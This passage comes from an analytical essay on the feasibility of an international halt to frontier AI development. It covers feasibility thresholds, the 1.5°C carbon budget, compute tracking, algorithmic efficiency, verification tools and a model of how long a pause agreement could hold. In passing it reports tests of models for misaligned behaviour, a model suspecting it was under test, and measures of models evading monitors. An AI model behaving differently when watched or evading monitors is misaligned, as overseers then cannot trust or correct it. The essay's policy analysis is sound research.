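The reply about agents seems right, and it matters for a halt because a shortage of trained inspectors in Canada doesn't limit Washington. The cake example is less convincing. It answers the worry that different goals compete for resources, but the 12 units and the $15 million are both needed for the same goal. Someone who can afford the flour or the eggs but not both can't bake the cake. The toy example allows for this only because its second row gives the chance of agreement *given that* enforcement is possible. Anyone who estimated the two chances separately and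 multiplied them would miss the cases in which getting one rules out the other.

### Cut-offs and dates

One way to date the closing of an option is to pick a cut-off and call the option closed once its chance drops below it. The date then depends more on the cut-off than on anything that happens in the world. With a cut-off of 15 percent, a halt in the toy example becomes feasible some time before year 3 and infeasible again by year 6. With Stemplowska's 50 percent it is never feasible, and with 5 percent it is feasible throughout.

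A cut-off also hides the comparisons Gilabert wants to keep. A 15 percent cut-off would label the halts begun in year 0 and year 6 equally infeasible, though the later one is 50 percent more likely to succeed. It would also treat the 0.20 chance of success in year 3 and the 0.30 chance that six years of preparation could produce as equally feasible, so nobody would have a reason to prepare.

The cut-off for feasibility could move with the stakes, so that a 5 percent chance counted as feasible when lives depended on it. Gilabert rejects this because it would mix a judgment about how good an outcome is into a judgment about whether anyone can reach it. It is clearer to estimate the odds, then weigh the stakes separately. Gilabert does allow a limited exception for facts that could in principle change but are so steady, in the situations people are planning for, that planners can treat them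 as hard constraints. Rawls, for example, assumes that modern societies face only moderate scarcity. For plans covering the next few years, the small number of factories that can make advanced AI chips might be such a fact.

Even without a cut-off, two people can give opposite answers about whether a halt is feasible and both be right, because "feasible" has several precise meanings. The meanings differ in which facts we hold fixed when we ask what an agent could bring about.

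| Facts held fixed | Could governments begin a worldwide halt in 2027? |
|---|---|
| Logic and the laws of nature | Yes |
| Also today's technology and the places where the chips are | Probably for large data centres; less clearly for small clusters and research |
| Also today's leaders and what they want | Almost certainly not |

Which of these meanings of the word matters depends on the decision at hand, and none is the only correct one. A legislator deciding whether to spend this session on a treaty should take today's leaders as given, because the session will end before they change. A campaigner should not, because the campaign aims to change what voters and leaders want. So nobody can refute a proposal by calling it infeasible without saying what they assume will stay the same.

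An option can therefore also have several closing dates. A halt could become infeasible in the sense of the bottom row when a government hostile to it takes office, and feasible again after the next election, while nothing changes in the middle row. Someone who says the option is gone may mean only that the current government opposes it.

The odds can still be a matter of degree within each row. But a comparison of a chance from 2025 with one from 2026 must hold the same kinds of facts fixed both times, or it will show a change in the question rather than in the world.

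### What "not yet feasible" means

Bourgon told Canadian legislators that the world isn't ready to stop AI development yet. That sounds like a modest claim, but one principle makes it stronger than it sounds. Southwood and Wiens, in *Devoting Ourselves to the Manifestly Unattainable*, note it as a plausible idea that some accounts of feasibility already assume:

If it is feasible now for an agent to make an outcome feasible at a later date, it is feasible now for the agent to achieve the outcome at that date.

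They add that this doesn't make it feasible to achieve the outcome now. Someone who can enrol in a Portuguese class today is, in that sense, already able to speak Portuguese in two years' time, but can't speak it this afternoon.

If the principle is true, "a halt is not yet feasible" combines two claims. The first is that governments can't begin a halt this year. The second is that it is already true today that they can begin one in, say, 2030, because the steps that lead there are open to them. Someone who doubts the second claim should drop the "yet". Wiens goes further and argues that it makes no sense to talk of turning an infeasible goal into a feasible one, since a goal that people can reach by a long and complicated route was feasible from the start.

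Silva's counterexample is same-sex marriage in the United States. Support among Americans rose from 12.6 percent in 1988 to 54.9 percent in 2014, and the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. Many people changed their minds, but part of the shift came from younger generations replacing older ones. In 2017, 73 percent of Millennials were in favour, compared with 41 percent of people born between 1928 and 1945. Silva concludes that legalisation had low feasibility in the 1980s and high feasibility in the 2010s, and that it would be wrong to say it was highly feasible all along by a long route.

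This doesn't quite refute the principle. In 1988, legalisation *that year* was hardly feasible, but the feasibility of legalisation *by 2015* depended on how likely attitudes were to shift, with or without anyone's help. Silva is probably right that legalisation by 2015 was much less feasible in 1988 than in 2014, since much could have gone wrong in between. But that only shows that the principle needs restating when feasibility comes in degrees. If a government has a 60 percent chance of creating the conditions for a halt, and a halt would have a 60 percent chance under those conditions and none otherwise, the chance now of a later halt is 36 percent.

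The arithmetic also shows why people disagree about the phrase. If "feasible" means only "possible", a halt that could be made possible is already possible, and Wiens is right. If it means "more likely than not", each stage in this example is feasible but the whole sequence is not. A government could then correctly say that it can make a halt feasible but cannot feasibly achieve one.

The principle affects the toy example too. The figure of 0.08 for year 0 is the chance of a halt begun *in year 0*. But the definition of F(t) refers to the best course open to the agent, and waiting or preparing are also courses. Suppose that the inspection tools take the full six years to build and are sure to work, and that the government can make only one serious attempt. The feasibility of a halt *at some point up to year 6*, if nobody ever starts building the tools, looks very different:

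| | Year 0 | Year 3 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halt begun in that year | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| A halt in that year or later, up to year 6, by the best course still open | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

In year 0 the government can still prepare and then act in year 6, which gives it a chance of 0.30. By year 3 it is too late to build the tools, so its best course is to act at once. By year 6 its chance is only 0.12. The first row rises and then falls, while the second falls from the beginning. In year 3 it is therefore true both that a halt has never been so feasible and that a third of the original chance is gone.

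More generally, nobody can expect the figures in the second row to rise. If a government could foresee better odds in three years, it could plan to wait for them, and today's figure would already take that plan into account. The figure can rise through unexpected good news, such as a breakthrough in verification. Otherwise it stays level at best, and it falls whenever the government fails to take its best course. People who say that an option is closing ought usually to worry about this second kind of feasibility.

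Governments can also agree on something now and let it start later. Silva discusses "sunrise" laws, which take effect many years after they pass. Opponents resist them less because the change won't affect them soon. Silva's example is a ban on advertising meat, which would have little chance now and much more if it began in 50 years. France decided in 2017 to end sales of petrol and diesel cars by 2040. Plan A, in which two governments sign in 2029 and stop in 2035, is similar, and it could raise the 0.1 chance of agreement in year 0 without waiting for opinion to shift. But Silva expects sunrise laws to work best where they are hard to repeal, such as in the US Constitution. A treaty is much easier to leave, and the MIRI draft would let a member do so on 12 months' notice.

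### When only intrusive means are left

A halt can also stay possible while the acceptable ways of enforcing it run out. Suppose that by year 6 of the toy example, inspecting data centres gives only the 0.2 technical chance in the table, but a government could raise it to 0.5 by searching homes and monitoring every personal computer. A halt begun then has a 0.30 chance if we count every means of enforcement, but 0.12 if we count only those a liberal state could justify. If the inspections stopped working altogether, the chance by justifiable means would be zero, while the chance by any means might still be 0.30.

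In a parallel case from Wiens, a society could become more equal only by authoritarian means. Greater equality would still be feasible, but less desirable. Wiens wants to keep moral judgments out of feasibility so that people can tell whether they are rejecting a plan because it is infeasible or because it is undesirable. That seems the better approach for a halt too. A government that confuses "we can't" with "we could, but only by watching everyone" may give up too early or build the surveillance without admitting it.

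Much of the intrusion comes from what enforcers have to know. Gilabert describes a state that wants to compensate people for having less natural talent. To find out who has less, it might have to force people into humiliating disclosures. Even if the aim were fair and the state could get the information, the policy would conflict with privacy and respect. A state enforcing a halt likewise has to know who owns powerful chips and who is working on which methods. For now it could learn most of this from a few large companies. If the compute needed for dangerous training keeps falling, it will have to get this information from more and more people.

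But the means a person finds acceptable depend partly on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Someone who thinks it carries a 10 percent risk of extinction will tolerate more inspection than someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand. Two people who disagree about the danger could therefore disagree about whether the option has closed, even if they agree about the odds of every route and the value of privacy.

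### The 1.5°C limit

Keeping global warming to 1.5°C is probably the best-documented case of an option closing gradually. Scientists measure what is left of it as the remaining carbon budget, which is the amount of carbon dioxide (CO₂) that people can still emit while keeping a given chance of staying under the limit.

Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) puts the carbon budget for a 50 percent chance of staying under 1.5°C at 130 billion tonnes. That budget is counted from the start of 2026 and would last about three years at current emissions, according to IGCC, a yearly set of climate indicators. The budget for an 83 percent chance was 30 billion tonnes. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for the year, so the world used up the smaller budget around September. If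 these estimates are right, the chance of staying under 1.5°C would now be less than 83 percent even if every country stopped emitting today. At current emissions, the budgets for all the other probabilities will run out within ten years. The best chance still available steps down year by year, as F(t) does in the second row of the table above.

Nobody can stop emitting overnight, so the odds fall well before the budget runs out. Suppose that emissions stay at 43.3 billion tonnes a year until countries begin to cut, and then fall in a straight line to zero. The total emitted on the way down is half the starting rate multiplied by the number of years, so a budget B allows a descent of 2B ÷ 43.3 years. For a 50 percent chance, that gives:

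| Cuts begin at the start of | Budget left (billion tonnes) | Years to get from today's emissions to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 130 | 6 |
| 2027 | 87 | 4 |
| 2028 | 43 | 2 |
| 2029 | 0 | 0 |

Each year of delay takes two years off the time left to bring emissions down. Rebuilding the world's energy system in six years would have been extraordinarily hard, and doing it in four is harder still, even though the carbon budget will not formally run out until about 2029.

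Meanwhile the ability to cut emissions has improved, like the chance of agreement in the toy example. In *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2025. Power sector emissions fell by 0.9 percent, but total emissions from fossil fuels and industry still rose by 0.7 percent. Fossil emissions are expected to fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, partly because the conflict in Iran disrupted oil supplies, but the Global Carbon Project doesn't think clean energy is growing fast enough yet for a lasting decline. The means of meeting the target are better than ever, but they aren't improving fast enough to keep it within reach.

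People have debated for years whether it is "too late" to limit global warming, and their answers have depended on what they meant. CICERO's *Can we really limit global warming to “well below” two degrees centigrade?* (2017), a commentary from a Norwegian climate research centre, concluded that the looser 2°C limit could still be met, but only in a model. The most feasible pathways all relied on removing CO₂ from the atmosphere on an unprecedented scale. The pathways that needed no such removal had already closed, and the commentary expressed doubt that the rest would work in practice.

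Jewell and Cherp (2020), in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, accept that the 1.5°C limit is technically possible and ask whether it is politically feasible. They break this into three questions: feasibility of what, when and where, and for whom. Answering them means listing the actions a pathway to 1.5°C requires, estimating the economic and political burden of each in different places, and judging whether the people and institutions concerned have the capacity to bear it. For example, a rich country that burns little coal may be able to afford to close its coal plants early, while doing so may ruin a poor country that depends on coal.

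Jewell and Cherp's questions resemble Gilabert's categories of agent, outcome and circumstances, but they count costs, which Lawford-Smith leaves out of feasibility, and that brings them closer to Wiens. Their approach is better for predicting what governments will manage to do, and it suits a question about closing options because both costs and capacity change with time. For a halt, it would give separate answers for counting chips, which would be fairly cheap for the United States, and for banning some kinds of research, which would be costly for every leading AI country.

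In October 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the UN Environment Programme called a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable" and said the opportunity to meet the limit without one had been lost. By the estimates above, roughly 95 billion tonnes of the 50 percent budget remained. Meeting the limit was still physically possible, so UNEP's judgment presumably rests on how fast economies can change. In Wiens's terms, the world had run into a hard limit on its resources. Under a strict reading of the binary test, however, the option was still open.

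The closing date is also less certain than it looks. heise online's *Global CO₂ emissions rise in 2025 despite all progress* reported a remaining budget of 170 billion tonnes, 40 billion more than the later estimate, a difference of nearly a year's emissions. The estimate in Climate Change Tracker didn't change between its last two updates, although people had emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between, because scientists had found that human-caused warming was rising less than they expected. So the closing date can shift by a year without anybody doing anything, even with decades of measurements and an agreed unit. Nobody has a comparable tally for a halt to AI, so any estimate of the year it will become infeasible should have much wider error bars.

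The climate case differs from a halt because countries that overshoot 1.5°C can still try to bring temperatures back down. This replaces the old goal with a new one, which can also become infeasible. Beament (2026), in *World goes over climate cliff*, reports that the research initiative Climate Action Tracker warns the world is heading for an "irrecoverable overshoot" unless governments start cutting emissions rapidly. The initiative expects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, up from the 2.6°C it expected a year earlier.

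Governments that failed to halt AI at today's level could likewise try to halt it at a higher one. Returning to a lower level would be harder than with carbon, because people can keep copies of any model whose weights they have downloaded. And if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to try.

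## Whether the technical means are eroding faster than they can be built

Researchers estimate how many AI chips exist, how fast better methods reduce the number needed to train a given model, and how long engineers would take to build tools for checking compliance. These estimates give some idea of whether enforcement is getting harder faster than preparation could make it easier, though a halt to AI has no counterpart to the carbon budget.

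### Why governments would start with compute

Frontier developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm in seconds, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. An AI chip, however, costs tens of thousands of dollars and can only be in one place. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "pause button" made of limits on compute. It also argues that regulators can set these limits in advance and act on them before a dangerous model exists, whereas tests of finished models come later and may miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

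Few companies design AI chips. The *AI Chip Sales* database from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. The chips also use a lot of power, so large sites that run them are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

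Governments could step in when factories make chips, when companies sell them, or when someone wants to use a lot of them at once. Al Ramiah and colleagues list tools for each stage, such as production quotas, a worldwide register of chips, and hardware that shuts off after a set number of operations. They think a pause needs hardware limits, tracking and legal force together, and say the hardware limits are not ready.

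### More chips, in more places

The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI compute in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPU chips it makes with Google, more than an eighth of the January total.

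At full speed, the January stock could perform a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under two hours, and a thousandth of it, or 15,000 H100s, could do so in 11 weeks. Real training would take longer because it falls well short of full speed. A thousandth is also the low end of the AI Futures Project's estimate of what a Chinese effort could divert without leaving clear evidence. So inspectors who had found 99.9 percent of the chips still couldn't rule out a secret run of that size.

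Chinese chip production weakens American control more than it weakens a joint halt. The United States can restrict what Nvidia sells, but it has much less power over chips that Huawei makes and installs in China. Those chips also don't cross a border, so they would not appear in the customs records that Epoch AI uses to estimate each country's share. Under a joint halt, the Chinese government would have to open its factories and data centres to inspection. As China makes more of its own chips, a halt depends more on its consent and less on export controls.

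Inspectors could also have many more sites to visit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that advances in distributed training could let several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, carry out one large training run. They expect cheaters to work this way if governments ban large runs, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. If the 15 million H100-equivalents were split into equal clusters of 100,000, there would be 150 sites to inspect. Clusters of 5,000 would mean 3,000 sites, and clusters of 16, the largest the MIRI draft leaves unregistered, would mean more than 900,000. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise governments to track chips from the factory, where the supply chain is narrow, and not to count on finding secret data centres.

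A halt would also leave existing models running, and the world can run them on a larger scale every year. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that capacity for running AI agents grew almost twice as fast as compute, which grew 2.6-fold. Unless an agreement limited chips as well as training, the available AI labour would keep growing during a halt, and some of it could be used to look for better algorithms.

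### What algorithmic progress does to a fixed limit

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this is happening. They used the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to put all the models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and the quality of its algorithms, b:

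C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds. They estimated it by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, since the models in a generation share the same data and methods. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C constant, log F would have to fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which means dividing F by about 6.

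The table applies four rates to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today: this one, the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues assumed in the MIRI draft, and the two ends of Ho and colleagues' range.

| Years from now | No gain | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² |
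| 3 | 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²⁰ |

A law that applies only above 10²⁶ FLOP would soon miss the models it was meant to cover. At the sixfold yearly rate, a developer who stayed just under the limit three years from now could build a model as capable as one that would take 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP today. Lowering the limit tenfold would offset only about 15 months of progress. Even the MIRI draft's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would, after just over two and a half years, permit a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today. After three years, 16 H100s at full speed could train such a model in about 11 months.

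Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit. The panel could lower it whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update the Act's thresholds without full approval from Parliament. During a halt, though, the panel would have less evidence, because nobody would be openly training new models that would show how efficient the latest methods are.

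Ho and colleagues' figures also show that a cap on training runs alone would slow AI progress but not halt it. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Algorithmic progress by itself would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year, so if governments had frozen the size of training runs, progress would have slowed by a little under half. This is a strong argument for restricting research too, as the MIRI draft does.

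The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Each LLaMA generation supplied only four models, and the estimated yearly gain is fourfold for LLaMA 2 but twentyfold for LLaMA 3.1. Ho and colleagues distrusted the twentyfold estimate but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their central estimate was ninefold when they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models. They also assumed that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, because they had too little data to check.

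That assumption is probably wrong. An earlier estimate held that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) could account for less than a hundredfold gain using small experiments and a survey of other work. The rest seems to appear only in large training runs. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the previous design to reach one level of quality and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the advantage was about 350-fold. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a method saves 10 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient.

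Small-scale tests point the same way. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data raised training efficiency 12-fold, and better model recipes raised it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year. At that rate, the compute required would take about seven years to fall a hundredfold, instead of two and a half.

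A dangerous capability might spread quickly from the largest data centres to mid-sized ones, then much more slowly to home computers. That would make a halt easier to enforce, because inspectors can probably cover thousands of sites but not millions. But this is an extrapolation, since Gundlach and colleagues' own models had at most 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model, and the study doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

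Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress, since some improvements are hard to recognise without a large training run. This would make a halt partly self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reading of the same evidence, that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because companies kept scaling up. If a cap led them to look for methods that work on a few chips, they might find some. Nobody can tell in advance how many such methods exist, so a cap on training runs would be safer if research were limited too.

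The sixfold annual rate could also be too low now. It is based on models released up to late 2025, and AP (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as fast as it was a year ago. If algorithmic gains also came twice as fast, one year would bring two years of gains at the old rate, or 36-fold. But the report covers one company and its AI development as a whole, so it is weak evidence about the rate of algorithmic gains.

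### What to measure if not the size of a run

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. According to a Chinese report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research.

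California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model by the 10²⁶ threshold, so they could already fail to cover models at the frontier. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. A company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for a rule that covers more of its own models, so the disclosure is easier to believe.

Readers disagreed about how much it changes. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user replied that "most" allows for the strongest models having used more, and guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶. If methods have become three times as efficient since then, matching that model would still take 10²⁶. Even so, a frontier model would need at most a few times the legal threshold, and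 the previous table suggests that this gap would disappear within a year.

Kaplan mainly discussed a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki wants labs to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lab would not go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's own models illustrate this, based on scores from Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI builds with Ho and colleagues' method.

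| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Developers could also make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, since customers don't pay for low loss. And a limit could push them towards small models trained with very heavy reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the smallest scored worst for misaligned behaviour (3.19) and the largest scored best (2.67). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested.

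Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a model's capability after all its training, its success at evading monitors in tests, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the labs would check them. These measures work better for companies that have decided to cooperate than for a halt between rival governments, because they require access to a lab's most secret models, while inspectors can count chips without seeing any model.

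Compute is still useful to regulate. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. An agreement could therefore limit the total compute a developer uses instead of the size of each training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In that model, cutting research compute to a tenth would slow progress by about 65 percent if labour stayed the same. AIs doing research could make up for this by adding labour, but they run on chips too, so a limit on total compute would also restrict them. Such a limit would be harder to get round than one on training runs, but much more expensive for companies.

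### How long the checks take to build

Scher and Thiergart reviewed ways the United States and China could check on each other. They assume "substantial political will", meaning committed support from decision-makers, so their estimates apply to governments that already want an agreement to work. On that assumption, they think verifying many agreements is probably feasible even at short notice. But they also say the vast majority of the methods they discuss need years of research first.

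| Method | State of readiness in November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips in data centres and install cameras | Could start immediately, with physical access |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Strong precedents from other fields |
| Slowing the connections between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing technology, and physical access |
| A secure processor added to each chip, which checks what the chip is doing | Less than two years to design and test one version, then fitting it to existing chips |
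| Re-running part of a company's declared work to confirm it | Needs a data centre that both sides trust, on which work must start early |
| Chips that report their own location | Probably needs chips that are harder to tamper with |
| AI models that refuse to help break the agreement | A few years for models of that time; perhaps extremely hard for later ones |

The methods that could be used immediately are also the most intrusive. Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often make up for missing technology, since an inspector inside the building needs less equipment. Better tools would mainly make inspections easier for a suspicious government to accept. Having the tools ready therefore affects both the chance of reaching an agreement and the chance of enforcing it. The toy example in the previous section treated these chances as separate.

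If someone had started on the secure processor in November 2024, a first version could have been ready by now. Yet the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 still said the technical tools for slowing AI were lacking. Meanwhile, two years of efficiency gains at sixfold a year would have cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 36. A tool designed to detect today's large runs could be out of date by the time it is finished, so engineers should design it for the much smaller runs that will matter by then.

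Checking of individual companies has improved somewhat. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves and promised to admit independent evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute between uses. The compute breakdown is a first step towards "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips have done to show that they had no time for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart propose that outsiders confirm the records.

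One outside check has shown how hard this could be between rivals. In November, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how far they depended on the redacted evidence. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security, and here it arose even though the company had invited the evaluators in. Chinese inspectors at an American lab would probably see less, and their government would have more reason to doubt what they were shown.

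None of these steps lets one government check on another. For large data centres, the means of enforcement still seem to be ahead of the erosion, because inspectors could start counting chips now if governments let them in. For small clusters, the tools are still years away and the amount of compute that matters is falling every month, so the means of enforcement are probably eroding faster than they can be built. The same is likely true of research, where there may be no chips to count.

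### What governments could win back

Losing track of chips is the easiest loss to reverse because new chips soon provide most of the computing power. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, governments that tracked every new chip from tomorrow would be tracking 84 percent of all the computing power ever sold within two years, even if they found none of the old chips. This would help Plan A more than it would help an immediate halt, because during a halt the old chips could still train a forbidden model, and a stronger one as algorithms improved, until they wore out.

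Legislators can also lower a threshold that is too high, though not for models that companies have already trained. They can require owners to move scattered chips to fewer places, as the MIRI draft would.

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, since neither the company nor a government can find every copy. A halt can still stop the frontier from advancing, but it can't reduce publicly available capabilities below that model's level. Chip controls still limit how many copies people can run at once, which matters more for large models than small ones.

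Published weights can also be a starting point for building a stronger model. OpenAI's o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored far higher, which suggests that further training can add a lot after the expensive first stage. People who download a capable model could try the same. The MIRI draft's limit on further training of older models would forbid large attempts, but inspectors would have to find them to enforce it.

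Published research is just as permanent, but much of the most valuable research is still secret. Anthropic's redactions kept METR's readers from seeing the evidence, but they also prevented the spread of methods that could speed up other developers. Governments could still restrict such methods while only a few companies hold them.

The same goes for models that companies have trained but not released. In November, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. As long as the only copies are on the company's own servers, a government could order it to lock them away or delete them, but such an order would no longer contain the model once someone had stolen or published the weights.

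## How long an agreement to halt could hold

Even if inspectors had working tools and Washington and Beijing had signed an agreement to halt, it would last only while each government preferred it to cheating and was willing to pay for the inspections. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this choice in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In Gan's main example, both governments have reason to maintain a pause for about a year and a half, but modest changes to the assumptions change that length greatly.

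### A leader and a follower

Gan imagines two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their frontier models for 36 months but continue safety research and keep installing chips. The pause begins when the leader's AI can do the work of machine learning engineers, a level of capability Gan scores as 0. A score of 1 means AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would get from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The follower starts the pause at −0.058.

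If the follower secretly resumes work, its monthly progress is:

progress = own research + δ × gap

Each month, the follower closes a share δ of the gap between its models and the leader's frozen ones by picking up knowledge developed at the frontier, a process called diffusion. Gan sets δ at 10.6 percent. At the start of the pause, the follower's own research closes another 2.4 percent of the gap per month, so diffusion supplies 81 percent of its progress.

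Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. The last stretch depends almost entirely on the follower's own research, so a country six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed *a* and the gap were G, the catch-up time would be:

T = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

Nobody has measured δ. The AI Futures Project guessed that the American lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan used those guesses to work out how much diffusion they imply. By the simple formula, diffusion would supply 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, and 58 percent if it is eight.

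On these numbers, the leader could stop alone for 12 months without losing its lead. A joint pause can last longer. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race and 29 percent if the leader pauses alone for 12 months. Joint pauses of 12, 24 and 36 months lower it to 27, 7 and 2.3 percent. But these figures assume that once one country has safely reached the top of the scale, the other country's AI is no longer dangerous. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 79 percent even with a 24-month joint pause.

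### Why time to respond runs out

The response window is the time a country has to act after a rival secretly breaks the agreement and before the breach becomes decisive. In Gan's main example, that happens when the follower passes the leader's frozen models, so the window is the follower's catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

In the model, installed compute doubles every six months, both before and during the pause. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so a secret programme that starts a year later, with four times the compute, does its research twice as fast. The table shows how this affects the window.

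| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Compute, relative to the start | Share of the gap closed per month at first, by own research | The same, by diffusion | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.4% | 10.6% | 12.0 |
| 12 | 4 times | 4.8% | 10.6% | 8.6 |
| 24 | 16 times | 9.7% | 10.6% | 5.7 |

The gap between the two countries' models would stay the same throughout the pause, but the leader's time to respond to a breach would fall by more than half. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a breach would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

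Gan's follower does only as much research of its own as a country with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would manage. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would fail to find a similar share of existing chips, 1.5 percent, under Plan A. A project running only on hidden chips could therefore be about as strong as Gan's follower, and governments would need other ways to catch it even after tracing nearly every chip.

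### What both governments would pay for

Next Gan asks whether monitoring can be strong enough to deter cheating and still cheap enough to be worth paying for. The answer depends on how much each country values four outcomes:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

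Gan calculates these payoffs from simpler numbers. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff and advancing subtracts 0.8. When both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

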